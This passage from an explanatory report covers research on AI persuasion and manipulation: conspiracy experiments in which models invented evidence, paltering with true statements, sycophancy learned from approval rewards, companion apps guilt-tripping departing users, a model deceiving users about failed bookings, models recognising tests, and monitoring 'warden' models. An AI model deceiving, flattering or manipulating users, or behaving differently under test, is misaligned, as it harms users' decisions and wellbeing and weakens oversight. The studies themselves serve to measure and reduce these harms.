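In the same study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash declined to answer 36 questions, mostly on political topics, giving a stock reply and suggesting a Google search. Refusing keeps the chatbot from spreading a rumour, but someone who has just heard that an election was rigged doesn't learn why the claim is false. Conversations with a model can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, so a refusal may miss a chance to help.

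Legitimate advocacy, fiction and teaching all use material that resembles manipulation. Google allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its ban on impersonation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets models quote extremist propaganda to explain to a student why it is harmful, but not write a new recruitment pamphlet, even with a disclaimer. Models may also translate or summarise some restricted material that the user supplies, since the user already has it.

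These exceptions depend on the user's purpose, which a model usually can't verify. A novelist and a real cult leader could ask for the same speech, and if the model can't tell them apart, it has to either help both or refuse both. Explaining how the speech manipulates its listeners is easier to allow, because the explanation is useful to a teacher but less useful to someone who wants to give the speech.

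OpenAI's campaigning rule restricts scale, so the company doesn't have to judge the user's purpose. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it also blocks honest people. A volunteer who wants 500 accurate emails about a local vote on a new library can't use ChatGPT to write them, while a well-funded campaign can pay someone to do it. If language models make persuading voters only somewhat cheaper, as the estimate Simon cites suggests, the ban denies the same modest advantage to manipulators and to the volunteer.

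## Does requiring a model to be accurate stop it from misleading people?

A rule requiring accuracy would separate the honest volunteer from the manipulator better than OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages does. The model could argue for whatever the user or operator wants as long as everything it wrote was true, so it could write the volunteer's emails but couldn't invent statistics for the manipulator. Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that such a rule takes away much of a model's power to mislead people and little of its power to correct them. But the model could still mislead people with true statements, and an operator may be able to switch the rule off.

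### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. Convinced believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways, so including them would have made it hard to compare persuasion towards belief with persuasion away from it.

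The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model told to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They typically sent it four or five messages, then rated their confidence again. In three of the four experiments, the system prompt also allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The researchers didn't assign anyone to a neutral conversation, because earlier similar studies had found almost no change in people who talked to the model about something else.

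For the first experiment, FAR.AI retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o so that it would hardly ever refuse. This version raised belief by 13.6 points on average when it promoted the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with its safeguards in place, and the results were similar, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. The safeguards made little difference because the standard model still tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, which fits the high attempt rates for conspiracy theories in APE.

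On average, then, falsehood persuaded people about as well as truth did. In the first experiment, though, 16% of the people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory. Promotion mostly made people a little more inclined to believe the theory, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

Participants in these two experiments also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and the model itself as more informative and less adversarial. (When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and left out conversations where the model hadn't complied, debunking got the better ratings instead.) People had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that agreed with them may have been more pleasant to talk to. A developer that relied on user ratings to find misleading conversations could easily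 miss them.

### What the accuracy instruction changed

In the third experiment, the researchers changed the standard GPT-4o's system prompt. They removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade.

To find out whether the model obeyed, they had a Perplexity language model that can search the web rate the accuracy of 95,707 claims from the first three experiments on a scale from 0 to 100. The table counts a claim as false if it scored below 40, and includes only specific, checkable claims.

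| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut its misleading effect by about 60%. Its debunking became slightly less effective, but the difference could be due to chance. This is better than a blanket refusal, which would also have prevented the debunking.

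There were two reasons for the drop. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't. It often began to lay out the accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's changing sides, but by a rough calculation from their figures, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it.

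The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers recruited people separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. Debunking worked about equally well on both groups, so the younger participants probably weren't much harder to persuade in general, but they may have differed in other ways. The researchers also hadn't registered a separate plan for this experiment in advance, and they describe its results as exploratory.

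The comparison is also hard to apply in practice, because the standard version was explicitly allowed to lie, and few operators would write that into a prompt. The bank's savings chatbot more likely has a sales target and no instruction about honesty. Adding an accuracy rule to its prompt might achieve less, because the chatbot was probably making less up to begin with.

### Four newer models with permission to lie

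The fourth experiment had 1,272 participants and used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, all with their normal safeguards. The system prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from their own training. The table shows how they responded when instructed to promote a theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
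|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 explicitly refused in only 15.6% of conversations. In 62.5% it ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so the people it was supposed to persuade came away believing the theory less. The paper's abstract overstates this a little by describing it as almost entire refusal, since the model still tried to persuade people about one time in five. But the result shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly keeps to the truth even when its system prompt permits lying.

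The other three did what the prompt asked and moved people further than GPT-4o had. Their conversations also contained about twice as many words from the model, which may explain part of the increase. Lying more didn't make them more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro and raised belief more, although the difference in persuasion could be due to chance.

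In this experiment, researchers tested the accuracy instruction only on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and not on the newer models. A more capable model may be better at recognising which of its claims are false, but also better at finding true claims that mislead.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion had a much weaker effect on posting. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which had the largest effect on belief, raised the share by only 8.8 points, which wasn't quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. However, the posts were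 hypothetical, because the researchers didn't want to cause anyone to spread a conspiracy theory.

### Correcting people afterwards

Everyone who had talked to a misleading model then read a notice that it might have used false information. In a second conversation, a fresh copy of GPT-4o with the full transcript rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below the start. The corrections also worked in the fourth experiment.

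This is good news for the participants and makes such experiments easier to justify. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because the correction came within minutes, from a system that had access to exactly what each person had been told, and after a warning that they had been misled. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot usually gets none of this. A developer that discovered its product was misleading could in principle send users a similar correction, but it would need their conversations, and by then they might have repeated the claims to others or bought something because of them.

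### Why persuasive models make more false claims

An accuracy rule affects persuasion because models persuade largely by supplying facts, or what look like facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of AISI's study of 19 models. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

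For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight strategies at random. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points. A prompt to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two methods that campaigners use, appealing to the person's moral values and asking about their experiences, did worse than the basic prompt. This fits the finding by Akbulut and colleagues that manipulative tactics don't reliably make a model more successful. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which OpenAI's Model Spec restricts in politics, added less than half a point.

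The researchers also had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because it is a correlation across strategies that also differed in other ways. The estimated correlation of 0.76 is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

The most persuasive settings were also the least accurate. Across the study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

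Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims in one conversation instead of about one.

This probably happens because models run out of good material. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a bot that has to give a million facts will eventually include some poor ones. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests the same explanation and stresses that the findings don't mean false claims persuade better than true ones.

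In one part of the study, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary prompt to provide facts. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. The fourth conspiracy experiment, where the models lied far more, is somewhat better evidence that lying isn't what makes them persuasive.

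The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable either. The researchers tried two ways of training open-weight models to persuade. When a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2. When the models instead learned to imitate successful conversations, their accuracy rose by 4.9 points and their persuasiveness barely changed. If the bank refined its chatbot by selecting the replies that sold the most bonds, it could unintentionally make the chatbot less accurate, and it would notice only if it measured accuracy during that training.

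### Voters in three countries

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises a study in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found a similar pattern in real elections. Their chatbots argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots had instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based, so they were already under a mild accuracy rule.

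They still changed opinions. Among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, support for that candidate rose by up to about four points out of 100 in the US and about ten in Canada and Poland. The 2,306 Americans may have moved less because both candidates were already familiar. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot became far less persuasive when it wasn't allowed to use facts. This is stronger evidence that facts matter than the correlation in the British study, because the researchers controlled whether the chatbot could use them.

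The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Two political scientists who commented on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, concluded that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are instructed to be truthful. A model that follows an accuracy rule as well as it can may still make errors, and those errors may help one side more than the other.

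These studies also suggest that an accuracy rule will make the most difference when few true facts support a claim, such as the claim that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals, and less when there are plenty, as there are for a tax policy or a savings bond. The rule may also do little against persuasion that doesn't depend on facts, such as getting people to plan when and how they will act. In AISI's petition experiments, this produced more signatures than giving people information did.

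### Misleading with true statements

Suppose the bank's bond pays 5% a year and the customer's present account pays 3%. Anyone who withdraws from the bond early loses two years' interest. The customer has £10,000 and mentions that she'll probably need it next year for a new roof. The chatbot has to be accurate, and it tells her three things:

- The bond pays 5% a year, and your present account pays 3%.
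- Every customer who kept the bond for five years got back all their money, with interest.
- Last year 400 customers withdrew early, and all of them had their money within three days.

Each sentence is true, but together they suggest that she can earn the higher rate and still pay for the roof. If she withdraws after a year, she will have earned £500 in interest and paid a £1,000 penalty, leaving her with £9,500 instead of the £10,300 she would have had in her present account. A fact-checker that rated the sentences separately would mark them all as true, but the chatbot deceived her if it left out the penalty in order to sell the bond.

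This technique is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists it as a category for labelling model output and defines it as presenting literally true statements intended to mislead. Since a model's intent is hard to establish, testers usually have to judge by what the text leaves out and what a reader would conclude from it.

Costello and colleagues think paltering explains why GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories under the accuracy rule. Even without the rule, most of its claims in favour of the theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly its average for all conversations. That comparison isn't random, because some theories have more true facts to support them than others (a theory about a government cover-up can cite real cover-ups, for example). But it suggests that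 a developer can't recognise the most misleading conversations by counting false claims.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how an organisation's goal affects the way models present facts. It used 160 scenarios in areas such as finance, health and employment, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. In one, a 60-year-old is choosing a fund for retirement. For each scenario, a model wrote two short summaries of the six facts, one as a neutral adviser and one for an organisation with a goal, such as selling more of the fund. The prompt that gave the model this goal did not ask it to mislead anyone.

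The researchers tested 12 configurations of models including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4 and Llama 3.1. The summaries included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under the neutral prompt and 98.5% under the goal prompt. But the goal prompt led all 12 configurations to move favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones and use wording more favourable to the organisation's goal. For example, one model's neutral summary listed an insurance plan's $8,900 annual limit on a family's costs as a drawback, while its summary under the goal prompt made the limit sound small.

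These changes matter only if they affect what readers think. Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving too favourable an impression in 56% of their judgements on the pairs JANUS had scored as most distorted, compared with 14% on the least distorted pairs. The scores evidently measure something readers notice, but two readers are very few, and nobody tested whether the summaries changed anyone's decision.

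The test probably underestimates how often models mislead by omission. A model summarising six facts can easily include them all, and a missing one is easy to notice. The bank's chatbot might be drawing on 40 pages of terms and conditions, and nobody would expect it to mention everything.

Giannouris and colleagues also tested a remedy by telling two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to cover all the facts and not to soften or amplify any of them. The slant in wording fell by almost two-thirds in both models. The favourable-first ordering halved in Llama and reversed slightly in Qwen. An instruction about balance can therefore correct some of what an accuracy rule misses, but the test covered only two small models and one version of the instruction.

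A developer could also directly test what participants believe after the conversation about the bond. It could ask them how much money they would have if they withdrew after a year, and compare their answers with the bond's terms. A chatbot that had misled them would fail this test even if every sentence it wrote was true. The method works best where the important facts are known in advance, as they are for a bond. It is much harder to list the important facts about an election.

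### Who decides what is accurate?

The penalty can be checked in the bank's terms and conditions. Most of the theories in the conspiracy experiments were also easy to judge, since the automated fact-checker rated 91% as false and 2% as true. But one of the common topics was whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute. An accuracy rule doesn't specify which side a model may argue on that question, or whether it may argue for either.

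In practice, the model often decides for itself what is accurate. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment on economic misconceptions in which researchers told ChatGPT to persuade people of the view that academic economists share, without fabricating evidence or deceiving anyone, but left it to work out what that view was. This is convenient when a model has to handle thousands of subjects, but if the model is wrong about the consensus, it will argue for the wrong view and still count as following its instructions. As the study's title indicates, people who think a model is politically biased are also harder for it to persuade, so a model may be less persuasive if people distrust its judgment of what is accurate.

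Using a second model as the fact-checker doesn't fully solve this, because it may have learned from the same sources. These studies therefore compared their automated checkers with people. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between their checker's ratings and those of professional fact-checkers. In the election study, politically balanced groups of laypeople confirmed that the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate. That makes it less likely that the checker was just biased, although a company that enforced the rule more often against one side would still face accusations of bias.

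Recent events are another weak point. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results from a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a model's ability to follow an accuracy rule depends a lot on the subject and on the product around it.

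A developer can avoid some of these judgements by setting a weaker requirement than truth. It could require a model to have a source for each factual claim, to say when experts disagree, and never to invent evidence. Those requirements are easier to check, and a model can meet them while arguing for either side of an open question. But they also rule out fewer misleading arguments, because a model can find a source for almost any position.

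### Could an operator remove the instruction?

If the rule is only a sentence in the operator's system prompt, the operator can delete it. The conspiracy experiments show what could happen then, because the researchers, like an operator, used commercially available models and wrote the system prompt themselves. When they gave permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always went along with it. A business that did this would break the usage policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the developer would have to find out before it could enforce its policy.

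A developer can make the rule harder to remove by training it into the model and ranking it above operator instructions. GPT-5.2 behaved roughly as if OpenAI had done so, though OpenAI may not have targeted conspiracy theories specifically, and the experiment doesn't show which part of the training produced the behaviour. Such training also doesn't constrain someone who can retrain the model, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o.

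Developers could also scan system prompts for permission to lie. A filter should catch explicit permission to invent evidence fairly easily, since honest businesses rarely need it outside fiction and games. But it can't flag prompts just for lacking an accuracy instruction, because most ordinary prompts don't have one.

The bank might leave the rule in place, because its chatbot can still sell the bond with the three true sentences. If a customer complains, the bank can show that everything the chatbot said was correct. To prevent that sale, the developer would need to require the chatbot to mention the penalty.

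## What reduces manipulation that nobody asked for?

A model can learn in training to flatter people, or to press them to keep chatting, even though nobody wanted it to. An auditor then has no covert instruction to find, as they might if a bank had decided to steer its customers by putting a sales target in its chatbot's system prompt. An operator who notices the problem can do little except add a line to the prompt, so most of the remedies are up to the developer.

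### How a reward for approval teaches flattery

Suppose the savings chatbot is still in training. A customer asks whether she is saving enough to retire at 60, and she isn't. The developer scores each possible reply for accuracy and for approval, which is the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up. Telling her the truth scores 1 for accuracy but 0.5 for approval, because many people dislike bad news. Telling her she is on track scores 0 for accuracy and 0.8 for approval. The reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

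| Weight on accuracy | Weight on approval | Reward for the unwelcome truth | Reward for the pleasing falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from accuracy to approval is enough to make the falsehood score higher than the truth. This happens once the accuracy weight falls below about 0.23.

A small difference in reward can change behaviour a lot. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Under the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of the falsehood by e^(d/β), where d is the falsehood's advantage in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally flattered one customer in five, the odds were 0.25. With the second set of weights, d is 0.04, so if β is 0.02, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up flattering 65%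 of customers. With the first set, d is −0.09 and the flattery almost disappears.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism in general. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual way of training on people's ratings. The paper proves that sycophancy grows when flattering replies are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring ones. In tests on a range of models and datasets, the reward's bias towards agreement predicted which way behaviour would shift. A developer could therefore look for the problem before training by checking whether the model's flattering replies score higher than its honest ones.

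### From simulated users to ChatGPT

In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement in harmful habits, such as drug use. Others wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

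The researchers then changed the first group so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from details about their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It behaved well with everyone else, so a tester who sampled ordinary conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking task the trained model then used subtler ways to talk people out of booking instead of lying. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior. The safety examples even improved the test scores of a model that was still harmful, which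 could easily mislead a developer.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their set-ups unrealistic. The study showed that this kind of training could go wrong, but it did not show how often that would happen. Five months later, a milder version of the problem reached the public.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.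 This explanation resembles the shift in weights in the example above, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and thought each of the changes may have contributed.

The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. User approval had probably distorted the model's training, and it then helped the update pass the checks before release. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

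### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. DarkBench found that some general-purpose models also foster friendship with lonely users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and repeated this 200 times on each of six apps.

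Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, or claiming to be hurt. These tactics appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37% for these five apps. They appeared in none of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

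Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone asked for this behaviour. A company might have written it into a system prompt or rewarded long conversations in training. On some of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, which may have come with clingy personalities. Still, the result for Flourish suggests that a companion app can work without such tactics.

To test whether the tactics keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people talking, but had smaller effects.

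Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, and anger led people to send more messages whatever the tactic. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, yet a training reward based on messages sent would count those replies as a success. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that measured only the next ten minutes would miss these effects.

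### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Warmth isn't manipulation in itself, but it can make people attached to a product that doesn't benefit them. AISI and the University of Oxford tested this in a trial that randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

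The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity or subtracted from it to make the model warmer or colder, at settings from −1 to +1. The warm versions joked, talked about feelings and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones stayed formal. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about British politics.

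In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful. But people who talked to the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Their moods improved a little after each chat, but less as the weeks passed. The warm versions had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

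Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, which they consider a sign of dependency. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had warm, personal conversations instead of cold, political ones. These classifications are based on four weeks of ratings and are not diagnoses.

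The trial suggests one way a developer could unintentionally train a model to be too friendly. Developers typically collect ratings after single conversations, but in the trial the warm versions' appeal in the first session was nearly three times their lasting appeal. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

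Making a model less warm should therefore help, but the effect depends on how warm it already is. Attachment peaked at a setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, so toning down an extremely effusive model might make people more attached to it. The median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so making it less warm should reduce attachment. People also grew to like the cold versions more over the month. However, 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

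### Changing what training rewards

A reward based only on whether an answer is right can't distinguish between two causes of a wrong answer. The savings chatbot may correctly tell a customer that the bond has a withdrawal penalty, then back down when she insists that it doesn't. Or it may never have used the bond's terms, and would have been wrong whatever she said. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin and Fox, 2026) calls the first failure "pressure capitulation" and the second "evidence blindness".

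They replaced the single reward with five: for resisting pressure, using the evidence provided, keeping a consistent position, not agreeing for the sake of it, and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a separate test in which the user hints at a preferred answer, although the training included no such hints. That is the best result, not the average, but it suggests the models learned something more general than how to handle the training examples.

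*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a more cautious remedy, which changes the usual training as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising above the original model's level. In the retirement example, the chatbot would still flatter one customer in five, as it did before the training, rather than two in three. The remedy doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes two older methods. Wei and colleagues trained models on artificial examples that taught them to separate the truth of a claim from the user's opinion of it. Papadatos and Freedman worked on the reward model, which scores replies during training. They looked for signs of sycophancy in its internal activity and used those signs to correct its scores. Choosing replies by the corrected scores made several open models less sycophantic. The paper's own method identifies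 the features inside a model that are linked to sycophancy and uses them to target the retraining, so it needs no large datasets or separate reward model.

All these methods address a model's tendency to agree with the user, which is easiest to score when there is a right answer. A companion chatbot can make someone feel guilty about leaving without saying anything false, so rewarding correctness would do little to stop it. A developer would have to penalise the pressure, or at least stop rewarding the extra messages that guilt prompts users to send.

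Training against flattery can also go too far. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, though much less sycophantic than its predecessor, gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A customer with a sound retirement plan shouldn't be left thinking it is hopeless, so a test for flattery needs to include good plans as well as bad ones. Otherwise, a model could pass by criticising everything.

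### Testing for flattery and dependence before release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users liked the model in trials and the only evidence against it was expert testers' judgement. This addresses its mistake in April, although outsiders can't easily check how the company weighs such judgements.

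OpenAI later added a test for emotional reliance, which checks whether a model encourages unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model from August 2025 with an October update that more than 170 mental health experts helped develop. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

That is a big improvement on the test, but OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which put the August model at a disadvantage. The difference in ordinary conversations is probably much smaller. Language models also graded the test.

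Results from 2026 are similar, with some exceptions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also trained it to avoid romantic role-play with users under 18 and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. In tests for this age group, Astra did better on emotional reliance than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the largest gains were on other subjects, such as eating disorders. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable because the tests and graders change, so these figures can't show progress since 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on a set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing.

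Tests of a model's replies can miss users' attachment that builds up over weeks, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### A second model that advises the user

If training leaves some manipulation in place, another model can warn people while it is happening. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a "warden" that reads a conversation and sends the user private notes when it detects manipulation. Unlike an output filter, it can't block anything. It also doesn't need access to the other model's reasoning or system prompt, so a customer talking to a bank's chatbot could in principle run one without the bank's cooperation.

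The researchers recruited 120 people and aimed to give half of them a warden. Each participant made four decisions with the help of an AI assistant: which candidate to hire, which files to let a coding assistant read, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. The assistant was honest in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as selling the fund that earned a broker the highest fees. Gemini 3 Flash played the assistant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, weaker model, played the warden.

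They also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 kinds of decision, with language models playing the users. The simulated results in the table come from the main comparison.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal achieved without a warden | 65.4% | 34.7% |
| Hidden goal achieved with a warden | 30.4% | 12.3% |
| Fall in good decisions when the assistant was honest | 8.6 points | 14.8 points |

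In the tests with people, the warden more than halved the success rate of manipulation. It worked best in the investment task, where it cut the rate by 45 percentage points, and worst in hiring, where the drop of 19 points wasn't statistically significant. In the simulations, wardens as capable as the manipulator cut the rate to 10.8%, and wardens no more capable than the users they advised still cut it to 13.5%. This is encouraging because a developer may one day have to use a weaker model to monitor a stronger one.

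The warden's explanations seem to matter, at least to simulated users. When the warden could only announce a risk, without giving reasons, the success rate of manipulation was 23 percentage points higher. Nobody has repeated this comparison with people, so some of the benefit to them may have come from knowing that a warden was there.

The simulations cost $1,050 in model usage fees, about a third of which went on preliminary tests and side experiments. The rest comes to around four cents per conversation, including the models that played the assistant and the user. A more serious drawback is that the warden sometimes gave bad advice. In the hiring task, it sometimes flagged an honest discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as steering, and in the investment task it flagged some sound advice about expected returns as suspicious.

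Half the assistants in the study were manipulative, but most assistants people use presumably aren't. If following manipulative advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than one conversation in five is manipulative. At one in five, it would prevent seven bad decisions in 20 manipulative conversations and cause about seven in 80 honest ones. With the simulated results, the threshold is two in five.

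This calculation is probably too pessimistic about some tasks. In the file-access task, people who rejected an honest request usually offered a sensible alternative, such as uploading only the files the assistant needed. Being talked into a bad investment may also cost far more than missing a slightly better one. Still, a warden seems better suited to conversations with a company selling something than to every conversation with a chatbot.

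The study is also less informative about manipulation that nobody asked for, because the researchers gave the manipulative assistants their hidden goals. The warden's instructions mention false urgency, guilt and impersonated authority, but not flattery. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's compliments may not want a second model pointing them out. If a developer trained the warden on users' ratings, it might even learn not to flag flattery.

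### Making models harder to persuade

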